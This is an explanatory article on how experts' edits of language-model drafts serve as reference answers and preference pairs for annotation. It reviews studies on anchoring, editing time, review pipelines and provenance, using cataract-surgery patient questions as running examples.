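# Expert rewrites of model answers as reference data for preference annotation

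## What is an expert rewrite, and why would an evaluator want one?

An expert rewrite is a language model's answer that a subject expert has edited. The expert may change one word or nearly all of them. Companies that build language models and researchers who evaluate them collect these rewrites for preference annotation, which means recording which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. The annotators can be people or LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score answers or choose the better of two. Developers train new models on the recorded choices, and evaluators use them to rank models.

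Choosing well often takes knowledge that the annotator does not have. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) worked with nine eye surgeons on 144 questions about cataract surgery from a chatbot for patients in India. One question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. GPT-4o, which drafted the study's answers, began, "No, a needle is not put into your eye during cataract surgery." Suppose a second model had replied only that surgeons probably do use needles for some steps. The first answer is wrong, but an annotator with no training in eye surgery could easily prefer it because it is longer, more confident and more comforting, and nothing in it looks wrong. One of the surgeons changed the opening to "Yes, needles are used in a standard way for some steps in cataract surgery". Almost any annotator who saw that sentence could choose correctly.

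Mistakes of this kind are hard to count because whoever counts them needs the knowledge the annotators lacked. Disagreement is easier to measure. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of model answers, from annotators who saw only the prompt and the two answers. An annotator's choice matched the most common choice among the other three 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for picking at random. Agreement was 71.9% on questions whose prompt included a text containing the answer and 59.5% on questions without such a text. Lyu and colleagues attribute low agreement to differing standards, because open questions allow answers that vary in content, detail and tone. That is probably part of the reason, but annotators who did not know the answer would produce the same gap.

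Specialists do not always agree with one another either, but LLM judges agree with them even less often. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), dietetics specialists picked the same answer as their colleagues 75% of the time, while the LLM judge matched them 64% of the time. For mental health specialists, the figures were 72% and 60%.

An annotator who cannot tell which answer is right may judge the answers by how they look. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) notes that earlier work found LLM judges biased towards answers that are long, well formatted, free of expressed doubt, or from their own model family. At least two of these biases would push a judge towards the false answer about the needle. People lean the same way to some extent. The annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, and under one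 assumption, about two thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length. This does not prove that length misled them, since the better outputs may also have been longer.

### Two uses for the same answer

An evaluator can use the surgeon's corrected answer in two ways. It can be a reference answer, which the evaluator treats as good and compares with the candidates. It can also be the preferred answer in a preference pair, which is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. The model's original answer is then the rejected one.

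In the human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the prompt, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They had to put correctness ahead of length, fluency and formatting, and could declare a tie or mark both responses as bad. A reference passes some of the expert's knowledge to people who lack it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded model answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. With those aids, the task needed no specialised legal training, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Two raters are a small sample, and co-authors may agree more readily than independent raters, but the result fits the needle example.

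LLM judges can also benefit from a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs. The judge's balanced accuracy (0.5 amounts to guessing) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither the reference nor the relevant background knowledge. Part of that gain arises because a correct answer largely repeats the reference, so the judge only has to notice the match. A reference can hurt when many different answers are acceptable, as with summaries. With a reference, the judge began to flag correct summary sentences as errors, although this effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring rules.

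The argument for the second use comes from machine translation. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that ordinary annotation asks a person to choose the better of two finished texts. This is hard when both translations are plausible, because one may be more fluent and the other more faithful. Earlier research had also found such pairwise choices less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. An editor starts with one text and writes a second that should be better, so the preference is set before the second text exists and doesn't have to be guessed afterwards.

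This holds only if the editor changed something and the change was an improvement. When the expert approves a draft unchanged, there is no pair to learn from. In the English–Russian data that Berger and colleagues used for training, editors had left 5,263 of 9,290 translations unchanged. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which collected human feedback on model answers and edits based on that feedback, found that some edits ignored the feedback and followed the editor's own ideas. It used these as rejected examples, paired with good edits of the same answers.

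A rewrite used as a reference answer also has to meet a higher standard than one used as the preferred half of a pair. It has to be correct, because an error in it can bias every comparison an annotator makes against it, while the preferred half only has to be better than the draft it replaces.

### Where a good answer can come from

Rewriting is one of several ways to get such an answer.

- The expert can write it from a blank page, without seeing any model output. This is a from-scratch answer. Lyu and colleagues built the main part of their benchmark this way and hired experts to write 4,258 prompts with answers.
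- The expert can edit the draft, the model-written answer, directly. For *Beemo* (2024), a team of 25 editors checked whether each model answer was relevant, verified facts where necessary, removed errors, improved the style and proofread the result. The guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of the text. These people were experts in editing, which is a different thing from being an expert in the subject.
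- The expert can tell a model what to change and let it do the typing. At the Chinese developer Baichuan, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, describe, evaluators sometimes listed the typical defects in a sample of answers, and a model then searched for those defects and rewrote the answers that had them.
- The developer can adapt something that already exists. Official answers served as references in *Beyond Case Law*. Lin and colleagues collected good essays, advertising copy and popular posts and had a model write a prompt that each text would answer. Their reason was that annotators cannot be counted on to write well every time when a task calls for expertise or creativity.

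The choice of method can change the answer. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a second surgeon got the same false draft about the needle but could only give the model instructions, and told it to remove the first sentence. That removes the false "no" without adding the correct "yes". The shortened answer is better than the draft, so it could serve as the preferred answer in a pair. But it is a weak reference, because an annotator who consults it may still not learn whether surgeons use needles.

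### Why start from a draft?

The first reason usually given for editing a draft is that recognising a correct point is easier than recalling it. One surgeon in the study said that when she wrote from scratch she always wondered what she was forgetting, for instance in the long list of things to do and avoid around cataract surgery. A draft supplies most of that list. It also saves typing, which the surgeons found cumbersome. And because models write at length, the edited answer may cover points that a busy expert would have left out.

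Any of these claims could be false. A draft helps the expert recognise the points it contains, but the expert must still recall any the model left out, and may be less likely to look for them if the draft seems finished. Reading the draft also takes time. Another surgeon described the drafts as "a maze of information" and said it was not trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add and delete. A fuller answer can also be worse for a patient who wanted a plain yes or no.

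The main argument against editing a model's answer is anchoring, in which a value, label or text that a person sees first influences what they then write or decide. The web page *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* traces the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, and argues that people who see the machine's answer before forming an opinion will not judge independently. Anchoring may affect wording; according to *StalePO* (2026), translators who edit machine output "correct rather than retranslate". It may also affect judgement, as when one surgeon kept a draft's advice to wait one week before washing the hair, although he would have told patients to wait two. Accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement would have differed is called automation bias.

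A reference that keeps one model's phrasing may favour that model whenever a score depends on wording. Keeping the model's opinion creates a separate problem, because the evaluator would then be checking models against a model's opinion instead of an expert's, whatever the wording.

Settling this requires a fair test, in which experts answer the same questions using both methods and raters cannot tell which method produced each answer. Sharma and colleagues designed their study along these lines, with three groups of surgeons taking turns at writing, editing and instructing.

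### A short history

Translators were correcting machine output long before chat models existed. The translation industry calls this post-editing, and the result a post-edit. Researchers soon saw that they could measure the quality of a system's output by how much correction it needed. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) cites work from 1994 that counted the keystrokes needed to turn a system's output into a standard human translation.

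Their own measure, the translation edit rate, is the smallest number of edits that turns the output into a reference translation, divided by the average length of the references in words. An edit is inserting, deleting or replacing one word, or moving a phrase of any length. In one of their examples, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine's output is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The meaning is the same apart from the missing "American", but the measure counts one move, two replacements and one insertion. Four edits divided by the reference's 13 words give an error rate of 31%.

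Snover and colleagues asked people to edit machine translations only until they were fluent and had the right meaning, then used each post-edit as the reference. They called the resulting score the human-targeted edit rate. On 100 Arabic sentences and two translation systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with four ordinary references to 33.5% with the post-edit. The score also tracked human judgements of quality better than BLEU, then the most widely used automatic measure. The research programme GALE planned to use the human-targeted rate in that year's evaluations.

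The study gives an early hint of the anchoring problem. Other annotators, who had not seen the machine's output, checked the post-edits and changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence. Error rates rose because the first editors had "typically erred in favor of the system output". Anchoring does not fully explain this, since most of the corrections fixed small slips such as verb tense and the first editors had been coached to make few changes. Snover and colleagues wanted a reference close to the output, so they made a new one for each system. An evaluator who edits one model's draft and then scores every other model against it loses that safeguard.

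*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) applies the 2006 idea to model-written replies to patients, though no clinician has to edit anything. A fine-tuned LLM judge compares the draft with an expert's reply and counts what the clinician could keep, would delete and would have to add. The score is twice the kept content, divided by the sum of twice the kept content, the deletions and the additions.

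Developers of chat models came to editing differently. Early instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, relied heavily on demonstrations, answers that annotators wrote by hand for the model to imitate. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations for the models in *Llama 2* (2023) and then stopped. Its researchers had checked 180 examples by hand and found the model's own outputs "often competitive" with the handwritten ones, so they moved effort to comparisons and eventually gathered more than a million. Those 180 examples are weak evidence for such a large change, but the researchers also argued more generally that annotators write very unevenly and that a model imitating them can be no better than the best writer among them, whereas people can judge work they could not have produced themselves.

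Those remarks are about models that newer ones have long since surpassed, which if anything strengthens the argument. But comparing answers also has a limit, because when both are bad, choosing the better one doesn't give the developer a good one. In 2024, Baichuan's annotators ranked several sampled answers to each prompt and had to rewrite the best one if it fell below the standard.

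## How is a rewrite made, from draft to approved answer?

Before an expert edits a model's answer, someone has to choose the question, generate the answer and decide that it is worth editing. A reviewer then usually checks the expert's version and may change it again. A mistake at any of these steps can end up in the final answer, where it may be hard to notice.

### Choosing the prompts

Easy questions waste an expert's time, because the model has already answered them well. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year, one at IBM and one at an outside firm. Each annotator held a conversation with a system that answers from passages it finds in a document collection, and corrected its answers along the way. In the pilot, a conversation had about four questions, and annotators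 edited only one or two of the answers. The researchers then asked for questions hard enough that the first answer would need editing. In the main phase, IBM's annotators edited an average of 7.0 answers in conversations of 7.6 questions, and the outside firm's annotators edited 3.0 out of 4.2.

The rise is partly a result of the study's design, since annotators could discard a question that the model answered correctly on its first try. The researchers also treated many edits as a sign of a good conversation, and their software warned annotators who had made few. That gave annotators a reason to edit answers that were already fine. A text-overlap score separated major edits from typo fixes, but it wouldn't show whether a new paragraph was needed.

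In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) looked for failures more directly. Their dataset, NADA, is meant to align models with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts wrote the prompts over about a year. The team gave each prompt to three models, including one they planned to train, and the expert marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept the prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable. Sometimes the experts started from a distinction that a good answer should draw, such as that between scholarly consensus and legitimate disagreement, and wrote a question to test whether the models drew it.

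Choosing prompts that models fail is an efficient way to find work for experts, but these prompts are not a fair sample of what people ask. A model used to select them may also look worse on them than one that wasn't, since some were included only because that model failed them. Sencar and colleagues avoided this in their evaluation by writing 150 separate prompts without checking whether models failed them.

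For *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA researchers started with conversations that chatbot users had shared. They grouped the general and scientific prompts into about 4,400 topics, sampled evenly across them, and took extra prompts that looked complex. The resulting set is closer to real use, but it still isn't the mix of prompts a chatbot would receive.

### Generating the drafts

The model that writes the draft largely determines how much experts have to correct. NVIDIA collected two answers to each prompt from models ranging from 2 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and used the larger ones more often. It wanted to train models to criticise and edit answers of varying quality, so it needed some weak drafts. Weak drafts are less useful to an evaluator who only wants good reference answers, because experts would spend time correcting errors that a stronger model would not have made. However,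 the errors that remain in strong drafts are probably harder to notice.

At Baichuan, Lin and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the company's three best models, with settings that made the answers vary, and filtered out near-duplicates. More answers give the expert a better chance of starting from a good one, but they also mean more reading. Sencar and colleagues considered showing answers from more than three models side by side but decided against it because the answers were often long and reading them tired the experts.

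IBM's software let annotators improve a draft before editing it by marking passages as irrelevant, searching for better ones and having the model answer again from the corrected set. Fixing the passages first deals with the cause of many errors. All seven in-house annotators reported working in that order, but some of the outside annotators did not. Someone who edits the answer before checking the passages may polish a claim that has no support.

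### Deciding which drafts to edit

An expert who reads every draft will approve many of them unchanged. To avoid paying for those readings, an evaluator has to predict which drafts the expert would change. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, treat this as an optimisation problem with two kinds of error:

- a wasted review, where the editor sees a draft and leaves it as it is
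- a missed edit, where nobody sends the editor a draft that the editor would have changed.

They look for the policy with the lowest rate of missed edits among skipped drafts, given a limit on the rate of wasted reviews and a budget for the editor's time. Let η be the probability that the editor would change a draft and c the cost of having the editor read it. The best policy sends the draft if

η > α + βc

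where α and β are the same for every draft and neither is negative. The number α sets how likely an edit must be in general. The number β raises the bar for expensive drafts, and is zero if the budget is large enough not to matter.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. A short factual answer that takes one unit of effort to check goes to the editor only if its edit probability is above 0.3, while a long mathematical derivation that takes five units needs a probability above 0.7. The editor would see a short answer with a 40% chance of needing a change, but not a derivation with a 60% chance.

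In practice nobody knows η, so the evaluator has to estimate it from past edits. This is hard because the evaluator learns the outcome only for drafts that the editor saw. If the estimate is too low for some type of draft, the editor rarely sees that type, and the estimate is unlikely to improve. Sending the editor a small random sample of the drafts that would otherwise be skipped would expose such mistakes, though some of those reviews would be wasted.

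The rule also counts every change equally, whether it corrects a comma or a false statement about surgery. It therefore flags any draft that an editor would change, and an evaluator who cares about dangerous errors would have to weight those errors separately.

*InstructLR* (2025) describes a cruder filter at a larger scale. A Gemini model checked 50,000 drafts in Zarma, a West African language, using grammar rules, glossaries and 3,000 clean sentences. It flagged 4,563 drafts as top priority, corrected 2,535 itself and passed the remaining 42,902, or 86%. The value of such a filter depends mostly on how many bad drafts it passes, which can be learned only by having people read some of those drafts.

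At NVIDIA, three to five human annotators read each draft and wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback, beginning with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most. They excluded drafts that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because nobody could meaningfully improve them. They also excluded drafts that most had rated not helpful, because an editor would have to rewrite them entirely.

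Both choices make sense for training a model to edit, but they are risky if the goal is to produce reference answers. Keeping the three most similar opinions filters out careless annotators, and NVIDIA's inspection of early data suggested that the annotator who disagreed with the rest was usually wrong. On a specialist question, though, that annotator may be the only one who knows the answer. If four annotators had liked the draft that said cataract surgery doesn't involve needles and one eye surgeon had objected, this procedure would have discarded the surgeon's opinion.

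Excluding the worst drafts also removes the prompts on which models most need correcting. Meta saw a related effect while developing Llama 3 in 2024. It kept only the coding examples that an LLM judge gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because this filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

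Baichuan, by contrast, required its annotators to edit when even the best answer fell short. But the annotators never saw some of the prompts, because LLM judges scored the answers first, and Lin and colleagues removed prompts whose answers all scored high or all scored about the same. If all five answers contain the same plausible falsehood and the judges score it as correct, this filter removes the prompt before a person can correct the error.

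Meta's annotators had more freedom, and the rule depended on the task:

- For text, they compared two answers from different models, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and then had encouragement to improve the winner. They could edit it themselves or tell the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top.
- For questions about images, annotators could correct inaccuracies in the preferred answer but did not have to. Meta considered accuracy especially important here, but more editing would have meant fewer annotations.
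- For tasks involving tools such as a search engine, annotators chose between two messages and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation continued from the message they had chosen or edited.

A rule like Baichuan's, or Meta's for tools, concentrates rewriting on bad answers. Editing the winning answers produces more rewrites of answers that were already decent, but it can catch a single wrong number in an otherwise good answer. Catching such errors matters most if the answer will serve as a reference.

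### Editing the draft

NVIDIA had one group of people write the feedback and another edit the drafts. Editors received the combined feedback, changed the draft and summarised their changes, producing 14,461 edited responses. These were on average 170 characters longer than the drafts, mostly because of code, where editors added an average of 782 characters. The researchers think these additions were largely comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases. In the other categories, the average change was under 100 characters.

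Early in the project, edits often ignored the feedback. NVIDIA called these "bad edits", and annotators later reworked the same drafts. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened them by 33. The standard deviations were over 700 characters in both groups, so length alone would be a poor way to spot a bad edit.

The researchers' explanation is that deleting text is easier than writing it. An editor who admits that a draft has a serious problem must also fix it, whereas someone who only writes feedback just has to point it out. When the team inspected a sample of disagreements, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors, which is a good reason to separate the roles.

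A "bad" edit was one that departed from the feedback, even if it didn't make the answer worse. In NVIDIA's published example, the prompt was "Tourism marriage" and the draft was a list of facts about weddings abroad. One annotator thought the point about unique experiences was too generic. The good edit removed that point and changed nothing else. The bad edit also removed it, but cut a point about local economies too and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. Someone planning a wedding might well prefer the bad edit. A project that hires subject experts for their judgement should therefore be careful about penalising edits that go beyond the feedback.

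Sencar and colleagues let their experts decide whether to write a new answer, edit a draft or adapt material from outside sources. Experts could keep a draft that offered a useful foundation, but they typically replaced one that had fundamental factual or normative faults, lacked an essential distinction or reasoned in an unsuitable way. Such faults tend to run through the whole answer. For example, an answer about a religious ruling might present a disputed position as settled even though every sentence in it is true, so correcting individual sentences would not help.

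This freedom may lead experts to keep a draft they should discard, because replacing a draft takes more work than patching it and they earned a fee per sample.

Lin and colleagues sometimes gave annotators an LLM's critique of the answer to make editing faster and better. A critique may reveal an error the annotator would have missed, but it may also draw attention away from errors it omits.

### Reviewing the edit

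A reviewer can accept a rewrite, reject it, or correct it and then accept it. IBM's in-house annotators had all three options. They accepted 87% of the conversations from their own group and 69% of those they reviewed from the outside firm. The outside firm had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations, so at that rate about 42% of the 800 would have passed both checks.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to communication, because only the in-house annotators could talk directly to the researchers. But the in-house annotators also had more annotation experience and were paid by the hour, while the outside annotators were paid only for accepted conversations, so the study can't separate these causes. The reviewers also accepted 72% of conversations that a model had generated without a human annotator, which suggests that passing review is weak evidence of how much a person contributed.

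In NADA, members of each team checked the team's answers, and the team leaders periodically read one another's work. A Gemma model rated general qualities such as clarity and completeness, and answers with low ratings went back to the team leaders. The teams dropped a small number of prompts on which reviewers could not agree, which makes the dataset more consistent but also removes some questions on which experts differ.

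The text changed after the experts approved it. An LLM-assisted copy-edit corrected grammar, formatting and style, and a language model translated each answer so that the dataset had both Arabic and English versions. Software then replaced scripture quotations with verified text. The copy-editing instructions ruled out changes of substance, and team members checked the meaning of 50 random translations per team. Still, a small stylistic change can remove a qualification the expert meant to keep. If an evaluator wants to call the final text expert-approved, the expert should review it after all these edits are made.

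Review can even replace the human's answer with a model's. *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, compared human reference texts with outputs from three models in a blind review. A model's text won in 10.5% of cases and became the new reference. This may well have improved the references, but about a tenth of them are no longer human writing.

### Recording where the text came from

Sencar and colleagues report that experts took 543 of the 2,782 answers (19.5%) word for word from a model. The share was 0.2% in one team, 47.3% in another and 9.5% in the third. Pay alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since everyone earned a fee per sample. The teams wrote different prompts, and models may have done better on some of them. One team may also have had a lower standard for accepting drafts.

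The remaining answers count as human-written, even if an expert changed only one word of a model's draft. The team with 99.8% human-written answers may therefore have composed nearly all of them or edited nearly all of them. Even the newly written answers were not strictly written from scratch, because the experts or their teammates had already read and rated model answers to the same prompts.

*TalkFa* (2026), a collection of Farsi dialogues, compares GPT-4o's drafts with the approved versions character by character. Annotators had revised 63.0% of the dialogues. An evaluator needs to know how large the changes were as well as how many drafts were changed, because even if the share is high, the changes could all be spelling corrections.

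When the model's draft is based on a human text, comparing the original, the draft and the final version is more informative. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a model clarified contributions to a public consultation and annotators corrected the results. The final versions were closer to the citizens' original words than the model's drafts. The researchers infer that the model tended to add information and the annotators removed it.

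Like the translation edit rate, these distances measure changes in text, not meaning. Changing only a few characters makes the false statement "No, a needle is not put into your eye" true. The safest record contains the draft, the name of the model that wrote it, and every later version, with who or what made each change. Anyone can then calculate a distance or read the edits, which a label such as "human-written" doesn't allow.

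### Accept, edit or replace: three examples

Suppose an eye surgeon receives drafts answering three patients' questions about cataract surgery.

One patient asks whether she will be awake during eye surgery. The model's draft is: "Usually, yes. The surgeon numbs your eye, so you should not feel pain, though you may notice light and movement. Some patients also have a sedative, and a few have a general anaesthetic." The surgeon checks each claim, considers whether anything important is missing and approves the draft unchanged. She might have phrased it differently, but rewording would not improve it. The record should show that the draft was accepted and which model wrote it.

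Another patient asks how long to use the eye drops. The draft is: "Most patients use them for about four weeks. Wash your hands first and do not let the bottle touch your eye. You can stop early if the eye feels normal." The last sentence is bad advice, because inflammation can continue after the eye feels normal. The surgeon changes it to "Finish the course even if the eye feels normal, unless your surgeon tells you to stop." She adds that the patient should call the clinic about pain or worsening vision. The other sentences are sound, so editing is enough. The record should keep both versions, since the change is short but reverses the advice.

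The third patient asks whether a cataract can come back. The draft is: "Yes. A cataract can grow back within a few years, and you would then need the same operation again. Wearing sunglasses lowers the risk." This is wrong because the operation removes the eye's natural lens, so the cataract cannot return. However, the membrane behind the new lens can become cloudy and blur the patient's sight again, which a doctor can usually treat with a short laser procedure. If the surgeon only changed "yes" to "no", the advice about a second operation and sunglasses would no longer answer the question. She therefore discards the draft and writes a new answer that explains the difference between a cataract and a cloudy membrane. Because she has read the draft, the record should describe her answer as a replacement rather than a from-scratch answer.

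## Is editing faster than writing from scratch, and are the answers better?

Editing a model's draft is often faster than writing an answer from scratch, but not always, and much of the time saved can come from drafts the expert approves unchanged. Raters usually score the resulting answers at least as high as answers written from scratch. It is harder to tell how much the expert contributed to those scores, because some of the answers are mostly or entirely the model's text.

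### The cataract study

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, each eye surgeon produced answers in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, and changing a draft only by giving the model instructions. The software timed every answer and highlighted what the model changed after an instruction. The study ran in June and July 2025 at two branches of an Indian eye hospital, and every surgeon performed at least ten cataract operations a week.

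The surgeons worked in groups of three, and each member of a group answered a given question by a different method. The 144 questions therefore received three answers each, 432 in all. Every surgeon used each method 16 times, in random order. Afterwards the surgeons rated answers from another group, without labels showing the method. Two surgeons rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm.

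| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time, changed drafts | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average time, accepted drafts (calculated) | – | 21 s | 25 s |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

On average, editing took a little over half as long as writing. But the surgeons changed only 23.6% of the drafts they could edit, and changing one took them about as long as writing an answer.

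### Where the saved time came from

Accepted drafts took about 21 seconds each, based on the other figures. At 27.9 seconds each, all 144 answers took about 4,018 seconds. The 34 changed drafts took 50.2 seconds each, or about 1,707 seconds in total, which leaves about 2,311 seconds for the 110 accepted drafts.

Writing all 144 answers took about 125 minutes and editing took 67, so editing saved 58 minutes. If the questions were equally hard, each answer would have taken 52 seconds to write, and accepted drafts saved 57 of those minutes while changed drafts saved one.

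Surgeons may have accepted drafts mainly on easier questions, which they could also have answered quickly by themselves. If those answers would have taken only 40 seconds to write, the other 34 would have averaged 91 seconds, and editing would have saved about 40 seconds on each. Accepted drafts would still account for 60% of the saving, but editing itself would look much more useful. The study's data could be used to settle this, because another surgeon answered each of the same 34 questions from scratch.

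For instructing, the same calculation gives 25 seconds per accepted draft. The surgeons saved about 42 minutes on accepted drafts but lost 28 on changed ones, because changing a draft took 33 seconds longer than writing an answer. They gave 134 instructions to fix 51 drafts, and two of the drafts needed seven each. The model sometimes made the wrong change, such as removing the second sentence when a surgeon told it to remove the third. Sharma and colleagues think the method was slow partly because it was new to the surgeons, so practice might help.

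Drafts would save less time on prompts chosen because models answer them badly, such as those in the NADA dataset, since experts would have to change more of the drafts. If experts had to change every draft, direct editing would save about two seconds per answer at the surgeons' speeds. Instructing would become slower than writing once experts had to change more than about 45% of the drafts. An evaluator may still have good reasons other than speed to use drafts for such prompts.

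The 21 seconds also indicate how closely the surgeons checked the drafts. An accepted draft had about 357 characters, or roughly 60 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace and leaves a few seconds to read the question and think. That may be enough for an experienced surgeon answering a common question, but not for looking anything up. At least one surgeon knowingly left in advice that differed from his own.

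### Were the edited answers better?

The raters scored answers from both draft-based methods higher than answers written from scratch on accuracy, completeness and safety, most clearly on completeness. They also rated answers from instructing as safer than answers from direct editing, but the differences between those two methods in accuracy and completeness could have been due to chance.

This does not show that editing produces better answers than writing from scratch. In the editing condition, 76% of the answers were GPT-4o's text word for word, so the raters were mostly comparing a model's answers with surgeons' answers. Sharma and colleagues do not report separate ratings for drafts that surgeons changed and drafts they accepted unchanged, and nobody rated the changed drafts as they were before the changes. Some changes, such as the correction about needles, were obviously improvements,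 but the ratings can't show whether the changes helped overall.

The edited answers were also nearly four times as long as those the surgeons wrote from scratch, which averaged about 15 words. A longer answer usually covers more, so a higher completeness score is almost guaranteed. Length affects accuracy and harm less directly. One answer that did badly on both told a patient, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." It presumably did badly because it doesn't mention that some daily activities are unsafe for weeks after the operation. One surgeon said that he would forbid swimming for the first month.

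So part of the benefit of length is real. If surgeons leave out a warning because typing is tedious, a draft that includes it gives the patient a safer answer. But raters may also mistake length for thoroughness, and the rating scales didn't penalize telling patients too much. The surgeons said that patients need short, direct answers, and their edits cut the drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264. No patients rated the answers. The blinding was probably weak too, because raters saw one answer from each method side by side, and the 15-word answer would have been easy to identify.

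Length affects the time comparison in the opposite direction. The surgeons spent 52 seconds writing 90 characters from scratch. At that rate, an answer as long as the edited ones would have taken more than three minutes. This is an overestimate, since they spent some of the 52 seconds reading and thinking. Still, an evaluator who needs detailed reference answers would probably save more time by editing than these surgeons did.

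A trial at Kyoto University Hospital avoided some of these problems. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned doctors either to edit model drafts or to write from scratch. Seventeen doctors finished, and each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated eye patients. Both groups used templates with the same structure, so the documents should have had similar layouts. Blinded specialists scored the documents and the unedited drafts. Edited documents scored best in most quality domains, and unedited drafts scored worst overall.

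In this trial, the doctors' editing improved the text. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that the hospital used for its speed, so they may have left more room for improvement than a stronger model's would. The result is also weaker because only one specialist scored the documents for each patient, and the hospital's eye department had helped develop the drafting software.

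Doctors given drafts produced better documents but were not clearly faster or slower than those writing from scratch. They finished summaries 59 seconds sooner, on a task that took the others about seven and a half minutes, but spent 53 seconds longer on referrals, which took the others less than three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. All the doctors wrote the summary before the referral, so those writing from scratch already knew the case and could probably write a short letter quickly, while those with drafts had a second text to check.

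A slow doctor tends to be slow on all twelve documents, so 204 documents from 17 doctors provide much less evidence than 204 independent documents would. Both differences would have been significant in an analysis that treated every document as independent. The same caution applies to other studies with few experts.

### Checking a draft takes time too

Using AI drafts barely changed the total time clinicians at a Dutch hospital spent on replies, because they wrote for less time but read for longer. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies to real messages. When clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 when they started from a blank reply. They also spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The median totals were almost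 equal, at 153 and 157 seconds.

The clinicians chose whether to start from the draft, so the messages they used it for may have differed from those they answered from scratch. Clinicians started 529 replies from a draft, but the comparison includes only the 227 that kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording, by a word-overlap score. The other 302 replies took a median of 171 seconds. Some of those clinicians may have opened the draft by mistake, but others presumably read it, found it unhelpful and wrote their own reply.

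The replies that kept the draft were longer, with a median of 54 words against 34. As in the cataract study, clinicians with drafts produced more text per minute, which helps only if the reader needs the extra text.

Other studies of patient messages have found similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 primary care replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of model-drafted replies. Time savings were inconsistent in the studies that measured them, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

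Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* that professional responsibility limits how much work drafts can save. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports that a small Qwen model had drafted for patients with chronic diseases, and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 stood for their usual manual practice, so they noticed no clear saving. Zhang and colleagues explain that the doctors remained liable for the reports, so they had to verify everything, however accurate the drafts were.

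The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The doctors filled in a questionnaire, and the paper says that writing a report by hand takes 15 minutes or more but gives no measured times for working with drafts. The study also didn't test whether doctors would have worked faster with less liability. The eye surgeons approved most drafts in about 21 seconds, but they were answering questions in a study instead of treating a patient. The lower stakes may explain their speed, but the doctors' reports were also longer and combined medication lists, device readings and conversations.

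Zhang and colleagues suggest that future software could help doctors decide which parts to verify. Translation researchers tested a similar idea in *QE4PE* (2025), where professional translators corrected machine translations, some of which had highlights on words likely to be wrong. The highlights made translators from English into Italian significantly faster but made little difference for English into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without, some by as much as half. Highlights may save editors some searching, but editors also have to check whether each highlight is right.

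### Does editing feel easier?

*Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on grammar-correction tools, notes that besides time, translation researchers consider technical effort (the number of edits or keystrokes) and cognitive effort (how hard the editor has to think). An expert can save one kind of effort while spending more of another.

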